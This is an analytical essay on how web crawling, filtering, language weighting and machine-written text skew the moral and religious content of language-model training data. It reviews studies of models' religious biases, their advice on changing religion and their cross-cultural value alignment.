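A different measure of political leaning, based on the mix of registered Democrats and Republicans who shared a website's links on Twitter, gave a similar result. By this measure, 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites on either side. The gap is recent. In September 2022, 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of partisan sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

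Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb text from 2020 with text from 2025. The share from sources with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from hyperpartisan sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. When sources are classified by audience, the hyperpartisan share rose less, from 27.7% to 31.0%. The paper's discussion also gives larger growth rates than its results section. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the shift. Li and colleagues found more direct evidence of the mechanism in English state media. From late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets changed much less, a difference they attribute to publishers opting out. The controlled share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, or from 33% to 82% under an older classification of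 outlets. This shift affects a very small part of the corpus, since state media made up only 0.19% of English pages by 2025.

Losing neutral news clearly matters for a model's factual knowledge, but the effect on moral positions is harder to see, because neutral outlets take sides less often than partisan ones and so add less to any position's share of the corpus. Going by the Media Bias/Fact Check figures, the right's share of hyperpartisan text rose only from about 50.5% to 52.5%. The larger loss may be reporting that presents several positions to the same reader. The categories are also American, so they don't measure how blocking affects arguments for, say, parental consent to marriage.

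The mix of writing can also differ between developers. The *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde* are among the publishers that admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and shut out competitors. Websites can also restrict use of their text through their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that these terms restricted 45% of C4, while robots.txt restricted about 5%. A developer who honoured the terms would train on a very different sample of the web.

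### What the filters remove

Most of what a crawler brings back is menus, advertising, duplicates and spam, so developers discard a large part of it. Almeida and colleagues found that, for Portuguese, keeping only the main text of each page cut an average crawl from about 100 billion tokens to 45 billion. Removing near-duplicates took out 40% of the remaining pages. They then tried two published sets of quality rules based on features such as document length and punctuation. One removed about 20% of the documents, and the other, adapted from C4, about 43%. These are reasonable engineering choices, but each also determines whose pages remain.

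Developers usually filter pages by language early. A detector guesses each page's language, and a developer building an English corpus discards pages not classified as English. Detectors make more mistakes on dialects and on languages with little text, so pages in those varieties can be lost or mislabelled.

Quality filters need a standard of good writing, and the CCNet pipeline used Wikipedia. It trained a small language model on Wikipedia in each language and dropped pages to which that model gave too low a probability. According to Ziems and colleagues, such a filter favors English that follows standard American usage and is written in the third person, with a neutral and fairly formal tone. People seldom argue about right and wrong in that style. Someone explaining why she left or stayed with her husband writes in the first person and with feeling. The filter would therefore tend to keep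 an encyclopedia's description of a moral position and drop the words of people who hold it, although nobody designed it to do so.

Other developers train a classifier on examples of good pages or ask a language model to grade documents. The first method reflects the preferences of whoever picked the examples. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, which found that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit favoured writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. They also cite *AboutMe*, a 2024 study by Li Lucy and colleagues that used website creators' descriptions of themselves, as evidence that quality filters often systematically exclude particular communities and topics. Grading for educational value is stricter still. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that only 9.7% of FineWeb's tokens since 2022 score high enough for FineWeb-Edu,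 its educational subset.

Word lists are the crudest of these tools. C4's makers removed any page that contained a term from a list of slurs and vulgar words. This rule cannot distinguish abuse from gay men discussing their lives or people using a reclaimed slur about themselves. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's filtering disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. Classifiers for toxic language are more flexible, but they often show racial and linguistic bias too.

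### The weights in the final mix

After filtering, developers choose how much of each source and language to use. English dominates the available text. FineWeb holds over 15 trillion tokens of English, while FineWeb-2 holds about 3 trillion words across 1,868 combinations of language and script. Developers commonly add books, academic papers, computer code and legal documents to the web text, which brings in professional authors and leaves out most other people. Commercial developers rarely publish the proportions they use.

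Ziems and colleagues report that mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, a language that tens of millions of people in Indonesia speak. The Javanese text is about as long as a handful of novels, and there is 4.5 million times as much English. The Javanese figure comes from a later paper, not from mC4's own documentation, and it is suspiciously low. But even if the true count were a thousand times higher, there would still be 4,500 times as much English.

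Developers can reduce such ratios, commonly by sampling each language in proportion to its token count raised to a power below one. With a power of 0.3, 4.5 million to one becomes about 100 to one. The model then trains repeatedly on the same few Javanese documents, which raises the language's share but adds no Javanese writers and none of the positions those documents lack.

### How the stages multiply

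An invented example shows how moderate gaps accumulate. Suppose a group makes up 20% of people, and only its members, and all of them, hold a certain moral view. Members are 0.7 times as likely as nonmembers to be online. Compared with nonmembers at the same stage, members who are online are 0.35 times as likely to write in public, their pages are 0.6 times as likely to enter a crawl, and their crawled pages are 0.55 times as likely to pass the filters.

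| Stage | Group's relative rate | Group's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All people | | 20% |
| Online | 0.7 | 14.9% |
| Writing in public | 0.35 | 5.8% |
| Crawled | 0.6 | 3.5% |
| Kept by the filters | 0.55 | 2.0% |

The calculation is simplest in odds. If $p$ is the group's share of people, $s$ its share of the text and $r_1,\dots,r_4$ the relative rates, then

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{p}{1-p}\; r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4 = 0.25\times 0.081 \approx 0.02$$

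which gives the 2% of the earlier example, provided that everyone who writes takes up the question equally often.

None of the example's rates is extreme compared with the measured figures. People in low-income countries are online at about a third of the high-income rate, well below the example's 0.7. Arabic has roughly one-twelfth as many pages per user as English, a wider gap than the 0.21 that the example allows for writing and crawling together. However, the measured figures can't be combined into a full calculation for any real group, because some count people, some count pages and some count tokens.

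Replacing the filters with unbiased ones would raise the group's share only to 3.5%. Correcting the crawl as well would bring it to 5.8%, and the rest of the gap arises before any developer is involved. Restoring the share to 20% by weighting alone would require counting each of the group's documents about twelve times.

Even that might not restore the view, because the members who get through all four stages are likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the group, and they may think differently. If only half of the members who write in public held the view, it would start at about 1% of the text, and weighting the group's documents twelvefold would bring it to 10%. A relative rate can also exceed one, as it presumably does for vegans at the publishing stage.

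### Text that models wrote or influenced

All of this assumes that people wrote the pages. Jarvis and colleagues cite Dirk Spennemann's estimate that 30% of online content is AI-generated, which would make that assumption badly wrong for recent crawls. They also cite an estimate that ChatGPT alone produces about 0.1% of all the words that people and machines produce each day. The two estimates can both be right, because the 0.1% covers only one product and includes words produced off the web in its total.

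Neither figure measures what a developer needs to know, the machine-written share of new pages that survive filtering. Researchers can estimate that share by running a detector over individual pages or by looking for a rise in words that models overuse. But detectors mistake human text for machine text and the reverse, and people pick up the words that models overuse. Some pages are drafted by a person and polished by a model, and an estimate depends heavily on how researchers classify them. Filtering may lower the machine-written share by removing spam, but it could also raise it, because a filter that drops surprising text will tend to favour model output, which is usually predictable. Jarvis and colleagues warn that using detectors to filter out machine text may also discard authentic but rare or reclaimed language.

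Such contamination also lowers the floor on a rare position's share of the mix. The floor for the 2% view was 1% when half of the mix was human text. If models actually wrote 30% of that half, people wrote only 35% of the mix, and the floor falls to 0.7%.

Models also influence text that people write themselves. In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked Indian and American participants to write with and without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards Western styles. A page by an Indian author, which an audit would rightly count as human and Indian, could therefore become less distinctively Indian before a crawler reaches it. The experiment concerned style and cultural detail, so it does not show that anyone's moral views changed.

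Developers have to choose between older human text and newer text that models may have written or shaped. Text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is nearly free of model influence, but it comes from a narrower set of people. Between 2022 and 2026 the share of Common Crawl pages on African domains rose from 0.48% to 0.61%, on Asian domains from 6.4% to 8.9%, and on South American domains from 2.1% to 3.0%. A corpus that stops in 2022 misses those gains, though some of the new pages may be machine-written. It also misses later changes in opinion. Jarvis and colleagues worry that outdated or dominant viewpoints persist in models while new norms have trouble getting in.

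Newer text has the opposite faults, and many of the more careful news outlets have withdrawn from it. A corpus that combines old text in bulk with recent text only from sources whose human authorship someone can check favours institutions and established writers over ordinary people posting for the first time. The choice is hardest for the writing of people who came online after 2022, because all of their public writing dates from when language models were already in use.

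## Religious traditions in training text

Many moral positions, such as those on divorce, lending at interest or fasting, belong to religious traditions, and counts of pages by language or country provide little information about them. Researchers can also use religion to separate three things that arguments about skew often conflate: how much text mentions a group, who wrote that text, and how models treat the group.

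### Text by adherents and text about them

A religion's adherents write sermons, legal opinions, devotional blogs and forum posts asking whether a fast still counts after taking medicine. Other people write about the religion in news reports, encyclopedia entries, school essays, polemics and travel guides. Both kinds of writing add to the amount of text that mentions the religion, but most of the text that expresses its moral positions comes from adherents.

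An outsider to a religion may describe one of its positions accurately and fairly, but usually as a fact about a group, such as that many Muslims consider it wrong to charge interest. A Muslim writing for other Muslims may argue for the rule, or take it for granted and discuss which mortgage complies with it. A model trained mostly on outsiders' writing may state the rule correctly but not express it as people who follow it would.

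The boundary between adherents' and outsiders' writing about a religion is not always clear. Former members know a religion from the inside but may write to warn others against it. Clergy publish more than ordinary believers and may disagree with them. Missionaries who translate scripture are adherents, but they often write in the language of people who do not share their faith.

The amount of text about a religion can mislead, because the total can grow while the favourable share shrinks. Suppose 300 pages in a corpus take a side on whether joining a small religion is a good idea. Members wrote 100 pages in favour, and outsiders and former members wrote 200 against. Keeping this text in the training data holds a model to one third in favour. If a scandal then prompts 200 more hostile pages, the favourable share falls to one fifth.

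### Associations with religious identity words

The best-known example of a model's associations with a religion is GPT-3's association of Islam with violence. The 2020 paper that introduced the OpenAI model, by Tom Brown and colleagues, reported that words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions in its output. In 2021 Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou found that 66% of GPT-3's completions involving Muslims referred to terrorism, assault or other violence, compared with 5% to 15% when the same prompt was about Jews, Christians, Buddhists and other groups, according to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026). In 2022 Babak Hemmatian and Lav Varshney found that the association persisted after developers had fine-tuned models to correct it, and that it reappeared when prompts used common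 Muslim names.

These results describe models that are now several generations old. The likely cause is that much of the English text mentioning Muslims was news coverage of wars and attacks, written mostly by non-Muslims. This explanation is an inference, because the studies measured the models' output and not who wrote the training text.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) counted the words "muslim", "christian", "jewish", "hindu", "buddhist" and "atheist" in a random sample of about 10 billion tokens from FineWeb, an English web corpus. "Christian" appeared much more often than any of the others. Because they converted all text to lower case, this count must also include uses of Christian as a first name.

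They then used TF-IDF to measure which other words appear in documents containing each identity word. A word scores high if it is frequent in those documents but uncommon in the whole dataset. The strongest associations came from online dating. The word "dating" scored 0.212 with "jewish", 0.192 with "christian", 0.164 with "muslim" and 0.009 with "atheist". The most distinctive words for "atheist" were "god", "religion", "religious" and "church". None of the 19 words listed as most skewed towards "muslim" concerns violence.

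That list shows that the frequency of an identity word is a poor guide to religious content. A page advertising Jewish singles contains no Jewish moral teaching, and its owner may have any religion or none. A page that mentions atheists may come from either side of an argument about God. The list does not show that FineWeb lacks violent associations with Muslims, because the score picks out words that distinguish one identity word from the other five, and dating sites repeat the same few words across many pages.

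Searching for identity words also misses much of what adherents write. A sermon on forgiveness may never use the word "Christian", because the congregation already knows it is Christian. Outsiders have to name the group more often, so such a search probably finds too much text by outsiders and too little by members.

### Measured text and world religions

Christians make up about three in ten of the world's people and Muslims about a quarter. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center report, which found that 75.8% of people identify with a religion, leaving about 24% who identify with none. A proper test of skew would compare these shares with the share of training text that members of each tradition wrote. That share can't be calculated from the counts of identity words, or from the counts of websites and research papers below, because none of them records an author's religion.

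The available counts show which scriptures language researchers use. In *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research papers on language technology, for the names of religious texts. The same search could return a different number of results each time, so he ran each one ten times and reported the range. The table lists some of his counts beside the older Pew estimates he used for each religion's size in 2020.

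| Religion | People in 2020 (estimate) | Search term | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 2.38 billion | bible | 1,920–3,890 |
| Islam | 1.91 billion | quran | 291–547 |
| Hinduism | 1.16 billion | vedas | 22–51 |
| Buddhism | 507 million | tripitaka | 7 |
| Judaism | 14.7 million | torah | 25–153 |

There are about 1.25 times as many Christians as Muslims, but a search for "bible" returned at least 3.5 times as many papers as a search for "quran". (A separate search for "koran" returned 131 to 248.) Some results were irrelevant, and papers are not training documents, but the counts suggest which scriptures are likely to enter datasets that researchers build by hand.

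### Bible translations in small languages

The imbalance is largest in languages with little other text. Hutchinson explains that researchers turn to the Bible because it exists in over 2,000 languages, is translated with great care, and is often free to use in electronic form. Its numbered verses also let researchers match a sentence in one language with the same sentence in another. *The eBible Corpus* (2023) traces the growth of Bible collections from 13 languages in 1999 to 100 in 2015 and over 1,600 in 2020.

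The web has the same imbalance. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper that introduced FineWeb's multilingual version, reports that Bible websites, Wikipedia and Wikipedia's sister projects together supplied more than half of the documents in 1,320 of 1,868 combinations of language and script, or about 70%. Wikipedia contributes only a small part in most languages, so most of this material comes from Bible sites. The method misses smaller Bible sites that nobody labelled. It also counts everything on jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, as Bible content, although the site also publishes magazines.

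Hutchinson reports a lower figure from an earlier audit. Auditors of a preliminary version of MADLAD-400, another multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of 498 languages (28%). They found significant amounts of Jehovah's Witness text in 37 languages and Latter-day Saint text in two, and reported none from the Quran. The FineWeb-2 figure is higher partly because that corpus covers many more small languages and because its measure includes Wikipedia.

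Religious doctrine helps explain why the Bible has been translated into more languages than the Quran. Protestants have long held that people should read scripture in their own language, while many Muslims regard translation of the Quran as problematic. Mission organisations have also paid for Bible translation to win converts, so a Bible may exist in a language because its speakers were not Christian when the translators arrived. Many communities have since converted, and a Christian corpus may match their beliefs. Others have not, or have combined Christianity with older practices. Hutchinson mentions the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia, who reinterpreted mission Christianity. He also notes that some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to maintain their languages.

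The New Testament contains positions on many moral questions, including divorce, wealth and obedience. If most of the text in a language comes from Bible sites, the share of those positions in the corpus depends largely on which book outsiders chose to translate. Adding hundreds of such languages to a corpus increases its linguistic diversity, but much of the added text repeats the same book.

The effect of Bible text on a model depends on how the developer weights languages. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose training data kept FineWeb-2's languages at their natural frequency, with a quality filter only for the 20 languages with the most text. Bible pages in small languages therefore enter the training mix without that filter, but they are a tiny part of the total. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation models for 1,600 languages, reports a limit of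 50,000 documents per language in one part of the training data. Such a limit gives Bible text more weight than natural frequency would. The paper also warns that Bible text covers few subjects and often uses old, formal language.

A speech project at Meta came closest to testing whether such data affects what a model produces. Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, trained speech recognisers for 1,107 languages on recordings of people reading the New Testament. To look for religious bias, they listed words at least twice as frequent in their training data as in Common Crawl. They then tested these recognisers, and others trained on readings of Wikipedia articles, on the same non-religious recordings in 51 languages. The recognisers trained on the New Testament produced the listed words more often, by 0.7 percentage points on average. In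 Persian, whose speakers are mostly Muslim, the New Testament recogniser produced the words for "Jesus" and "spirit" four times in total, while the comparison model never did.

Pratap and colleagues concluded that the bias was slight. Their test is weak evidence about chatbots, though, because a speech recogniser has to transcribe what a speaker said and has little opportunity to add other views. The word list was also imprecise. It included "you" and "that" in English, and a Mongolian speaker judged most of the Mongolian words on it to be ordinary vocabulary.

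They also discussed the ethics of the data. Christian ethicists told them that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning, and they noted that the same is not true of every scripture. The ethicists' answer leaves open whether non-Christian speakers would object when another religion's scripture supplies the data for their language. Hutchinson counts this discussion as a rare exception, since most papers that use religious texts do not discuss the ethics of doing so.

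### Advice on changing religion

In May 2026, Israelsen and colleagues published a study of how current assistants respond to people who are thinking about changing religion. They chose 14 groups:

- Catholics, evangelical Protestants and mainline Protestants
- Sunni and Shiite Muslims
- Hindus, Buddhists and Sikhs
- Jews
- Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses
- atheists and agnostics

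For every ordered pair of groups, a simulated user said they had belonged to one group all their life, now felt drawn to the other, and wanted the model's thoughts. The 14 groups form $14\times13=182$ ordered pairs. The team put each question to 20 models from eight families (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) and collected 3,640 answers.

GPT 5.4 then scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). To check these scores, six people from the research group rated 28 answers, four for each score. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.96, measured by a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. The model's agreement with their consensus was 0.90, and 88% of its scores were within one point of that consensus.

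The validation is good for so small a sample, but the judge was one of the 20 models under test, and its instructions described the task as bias detection. The paper is also inconsistent about the one clear disagreement. It reports that GPT 5.4 rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers 0.8 points more encouraging than the people did, but explains the gap with answers that the people rated more encouraging than GPT 5.4 did.

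The team split the variation in scores by its source. The religions the user was leaving and joining accounted for 30.2% of it, and differences in how encouraging the models were overall accounted for 14.8%. Another 21.1% came from the interaction between the two, meaning that models differed in which religions they favoured. The remaining 34.0% includes chance and anything peculiar to a particular pair of religions.

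To rank the religions, the team subtracted the average score for leaving religion $r$ from the average score for joining it:

$$\Delta_r=\bar J_r-\bar L_r$$

Averaged over the 20 models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the highest values, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics had the lowest. All 20 models favoured joining the Catholic Church over leaving it, and all 20 favoured leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses over joining them. Models had 58% higher odds of encouraging someone to leave the Jehovah's Witnesses than to leave the Catholic Church, and 67% lower odds of encouraging someone to join.

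Atheists and agnostics had low values for a different reason. Models encouraged both joining and leaving these groups, but encouraged leaving more. The odds that a model encouraged leaving atheism were about twice those for Catholicism, while the odds that it encouraged becoming an atheist were only 17% lower.

The ranking is relative because each answer counts once towards joining one group and once towards leaving another, so the 14 values of $\Delta_r$ add up to zero. A model that warmly supported any exploration of faith would give atheism a negative value even if it had no bias against atheists, because leaving atheism nearly always means joining a religion.

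Averages also hide disagreement between models. Buddhism was nearly neutral on average because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two others strongly disfavoured it. Grok 4.20 favoured atheism and agnosticism, against the general trend, and showed the largest asymmetries of any model. Islam, Hinduism and Judaism were also close to neutral on average. The result for Islam differs greatly from GPT-3's completions, but advice on conversion is a different test, so it does not show that the old associations have gone.

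Different wording changed the scores but not the overall pattern, though the team checked this with only three models and four groups. The team asked every question without any conversation history and did not test whether the language of the question matters.

Five of the six authors work at Brigham Young University, which the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints owns. The sixth, Josh Coates, is at the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the work. The authors therefore have a connection to one of the 14 groups they measured, Latter-day Saints. They take no position on whether models should encourage or discourage conversion, and say an asymmetry is not necessarily a bias. A model may have good reason to be more cautious about a group that shuns people who leave.

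### Whether the amount of text explains the advice

In the simplest version of the skew argument, models favour the groups with the most text. Israelsen and colleagues did not measure training text, so comparing their results with this prediction involves inference. Models favoured Catholics, who are numerous and have published a great deal, as the argument predicts. Contrary to the prediction, models also favoured Sikhs and Bahá'ís, who together make up well under 1% of the world's population and presumably write a small fraction of English web pages, and models disfavoured atheists and agnostics, who seem well represented in English-language discussion online.

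Jehovah's Witnesses are the hardest case to explain by the amount of text alone. Like Bahá'ís, they number in the millions, but the two groups came out at opposite ends of the ranking. Jehovah's Witnesses also publish an unusually large amount of text. Hutchinson describes JW300, a dataset that researchers built from jw.org, with about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages. Despite this abundance of text by adherents, models did not recommend the religion.

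Text about the group may explain this better. When a simulated Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited former members' accounts and a history of failed prophecies. GPT 5.4 advised a Protestant with the same interest to read former members' testimonies and critiques by other Christians. Much of this material is probably in English, while a large part of the Witnesses' own text is spread over hundreds of languages. English text about Sikhs and Bahá'ís may be mostly neutral introductions, with few warnings from people who left.

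This explanation still gives the corpus a role, but it is hard to test. Without a count of who wrote about each religion and what stance they took, a similar explanation could fit almost any ranking. Making that count before looking at a model's answers would show whether text about a group predicts how models treat it.

Israelsen and colleagues think post-training plays a crucial role. Differences between models, together with their interaction with religion, accounted for about 36% of the variation, and they doubt that raw pretraining data alone could explain this. Their argument is plausible because developers use much of the same web text but choose their own demonstrations and raters. It isn't conclusive, though, because developers also filter and weight that text differently. The 30.2% that depended on religion alone could come from shared web text or from similar post-training, for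 instance if several developers taught their models to warn people about groups that control their members closely. The study tested only finished assistants, so it cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

A model could also favour a group without representing its moral positions. It could encourage every user drawn to Sikhism and still never reason from a Sikh standpoint when someone asks about divorce or debt. Israelsen and colleagues cite earlier work finding that models over-represent Western secular identities when they answer questions about religion and morals. A model could therefore answer moral questions from a largely secular standpoint and still encourage an atheist to explore a religion.

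## Whether a model's values follow the make-up of its corpus

Israelsen and colleagues could not tell whether web text or post-training produced the models' advice about religion. Research on models' other values has the same problem. Most studies compare a model's answers with people's survey answers and find that they resemble those of Western populations, who also wrote a disproportionate share of the training text. That text could explain the resemblance, but so could post-training or the way researchers asked the questions.

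### How researchers compare a model with a population

Researchers usually measure a model's values with survey questions that people have already answered. According to *Inglehart's values*, a list of survey items, one World Values Survey question asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). Another asks whether abortion can always be justified, never be justified or something in between. Researchers put such a question to a model and tell it to reply with only a number. They then ask many times, or read off the probability the model gives each option, to get a distribution of answers they can compare with a country's.

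The simplest score, the difference between the two averages, can mislead. If half of a country answers 1 on abortion and half answers 10, the average is 5.5. A model that always answers 5 or 6 then looks almost perfect, although nobody in the country gave either answer.

Scores based on whole distributions avoid this. According to Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Esin Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance in 2023 to compare models with cross-national surveys. If $P_i$ is the share of people who choose option $i$, $Q_i$ is the model's share and $M_i$ is the average of the two, then

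$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If 20% of people hold a view and a model expresses it 2% of the time, the distance is about 0.26. If the model stopped expressing the view, the distance would rise only to 0.33. The distance therefore shows that the model under-represents the view, but it hardly distinguishes a view the model rarely expresses from one it has lost.

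Other studies place models on a cultural map based on the work of Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map uses answers to ten survey questions on subjects such as religion, abortion, national pride and trust in other people. Principal component analysis finds the two weighted combinations of answers on which countries differ most, and these form the map's axes. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Applying the same weights to a model's ten answers gives the model a position among the countries.

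All these scores compare a model's answers with the share of people who hold each view, so a model could match its corpus exactly and still differ greatly from the survey results. To show that a model's values follow its corpus, a researcher would have to know what share of the text takes each position, or change the text and see whether the answers change.

### Early results

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave models a set of psychological measures. According to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), the models' answers were outliers in the cross-cultural data and most resembled those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. Durmus and colleagues found gaps between the answers of models and those of national populations, which persisted even when they told a model to answer for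 a particular country. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a cultural map based on survey data from 107 countries, and the models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers attributed this to the training data, though their evidence was only a comparison of the models' answers with surveys.

Not all results agreed. *AI Psychometrics* reports that several models put more weight than politically moderate Americans did on authority, loyalty and purity, values that conservative Americans usually stress. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, compared the answers of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, with those of national populations. When the question was whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. The resemblance to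 Western populations is therefore an average over many questions, and it can reverse on a single one.

### What models believe other countries believe

The largest recent comparison is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). It uses a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards should match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that 90,802 people in 48 countries had completed the questionnaire. The team asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, and collected 103,680 responses. They ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

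They scored each country by treating the six averages as coordinates and measuring the straight-line distance between the estimate and the survey. An error of half a point on every concern would give a distance of about 1.2. The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated overall moral concern in the United States, Canada and Australia and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also underestimated equality and purity in most countries.

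Two further tests showed the same pattern. In one, the team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, prompted the models in the local languages, and again found underestimates for non-Western populations. The other used a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The human data are also skewed, however. The team collected the main sample online, so it leaves out people who are not online, as training text does, and they adjusted it only for age and sex.

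Zewail and colleagues measured models' estimates of other people's values, not the values the models themselves express. A model could predict exactly how Moroccans feel about purity and still give advice that ignores it. But one would expect the errors in these estimates if the models had been trained on little text by the people concerned. Atari notes that estimates may be more accurate for countries with a free press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. People there can publish their views openly, which fits a corpus explanation, but both countries are also rich and Western. He thinks both the training data and the later "debiasing" of chatbots contributed to the errors.

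### Advice to users in ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured the values that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash express when they give advice on ten personal dilemmas. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career, and in another, a family is pressing for an arranged marriage. The prompts represented users from ten countries, some in English and some in the local language, and some added a sentence naming the user's country. (The paper counts seven languages, but nine appear in its list of countries.) Two other language models then rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

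Jeripity Venkata compared each answer with a figure for the country's own values from the World Values Survey, on the same 1-to-5 scale. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figure. It was 1.85 points more individualist for Nigeria and 0.82 points more for India, but 0.43 points less for Japan. Jeripity Venkata takes the result for Japan as a sign that models reflect an outdated stereotype of the country as a group-oriented society.

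The accuracy of these gaps depends on the survey figures, and most of those seem to come from the wrong questions. The paper identifies five survey items by number, but in the World Values Survey's questionnaire for the same wave, four of those numbers belong to questions on other subjects.

| Item | Subject according to the audit | Question in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Q31 | Obedience | Do men make better business executives than women? |
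| Q45 | Divorce | Would greater respect for authority be a good thing? |
| Q71 | Deference to authority | How much confidence do you have in the government? |
| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence do you have in universities? |

Only Q6, on the importance of religion, matches. The survey archive behind IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) also labels Q45 as respect for authority.

Judging by the figures, the audit seems to have taken its data from the wrong questions, not just mislabelled the right ones. On the supposed gender item, Nigeria scores as more individualist than Germany (2.40 against 2.09), which would be surprising for views on women's careers but not for confidence in universities. On the supposed authority item, China has the lowest possible score and Mexico the highest, which looks much more like trust in government. The audit's largest gap for any dilemma, +1.85 for the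 woman whose husband wants her at home, therefore probably compares the models' advice with data on confidence in universities.

The calculation probably stretched the survey figures between the lowest and highest countries, so the size of a gap depends on which countries the comparison includes. According to the paper, a score of 5.00 instead means that a country's average lies at the very end of the survey's answer scale. But Japan scores 5.00 on religion, which would require every Japanese respondent to have called religion "not at all important". Japan scores 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, where no advice could be more individualist than the survey figure, and Nigeria scores 1.00 or 1.09 on the same four. Much of the contrast between the two countries comes from these figures, because the advice was similar, averaging about 3.9 for Nigerian users and 3.7 for Japanese ones.

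The paper's tables also imply a gap of about +0.65 even for American users. They imply larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil than for India, although the paper names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps.

The ratings of the advice do not depend on the survey figures. They averaged 4.2 for American and German users and 3.0, the midpoint, for Indian users, and were above 3.6 for the other seven countries. The models gave fairly individualist advice nearly everywhere, with some adjustment. Even this evidence is limited, because the two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58) and, as Jeripity Venkata notes, may share the bias under study. Several dilemmas also include what the user wants. The married woman, for example, says she does not want to give up her career, and an adviser who puts family duty first might still begin with that.

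The language comparison tests the effect of the corpus more directly. If text in a language gave a model its speakers' values, prompting in that language should move the model's advice towards those values. When prompts named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4's did not change significantly. These shifts are small, and the translations came from Google Translate. But the developers presumably draw on much of the same web, so the opposite shifts suggest that the text available in a language doesn't by itself determine the values in a model's advice.

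### Tracing outputs to documents

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, examined a training corpus rather than a survey. They studied OLMo-7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute, because its training corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures. They did the same for clothing. Another model then picked out the foods and garments, which the paper calls symbols.

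Their method, MEMOED, decides whether the model learned to link a symbol with a culture from particular documents. It works in these steps:

1. Find the documents in Dolma that mention both the symbol and the culture.
2. Keep a document if the two mentions are close enough for the model to have seen them together in training (within 2,048 tokens) and if it mentions that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. A document that mentions the culture somewhat less often, but at least half as often as the others, counts only if the two mentions are within two sentences of each other.
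3. Divide the number of documents kept by the number of all documents that mention the symbol. This gives the culture's contribution score for that symbol.
4. Compare the scores of all the cultures for which the model produced the symbol. If a culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, the symbol counts as memorised for that culture.

Biryani, for example, passes this test for India, but roast turkey does not pass it for any culture. When a symbol appeared for five cultures or fewer, Li, Goel and colleagues chose the culture with the highest score, if that score exceeded a minimum.

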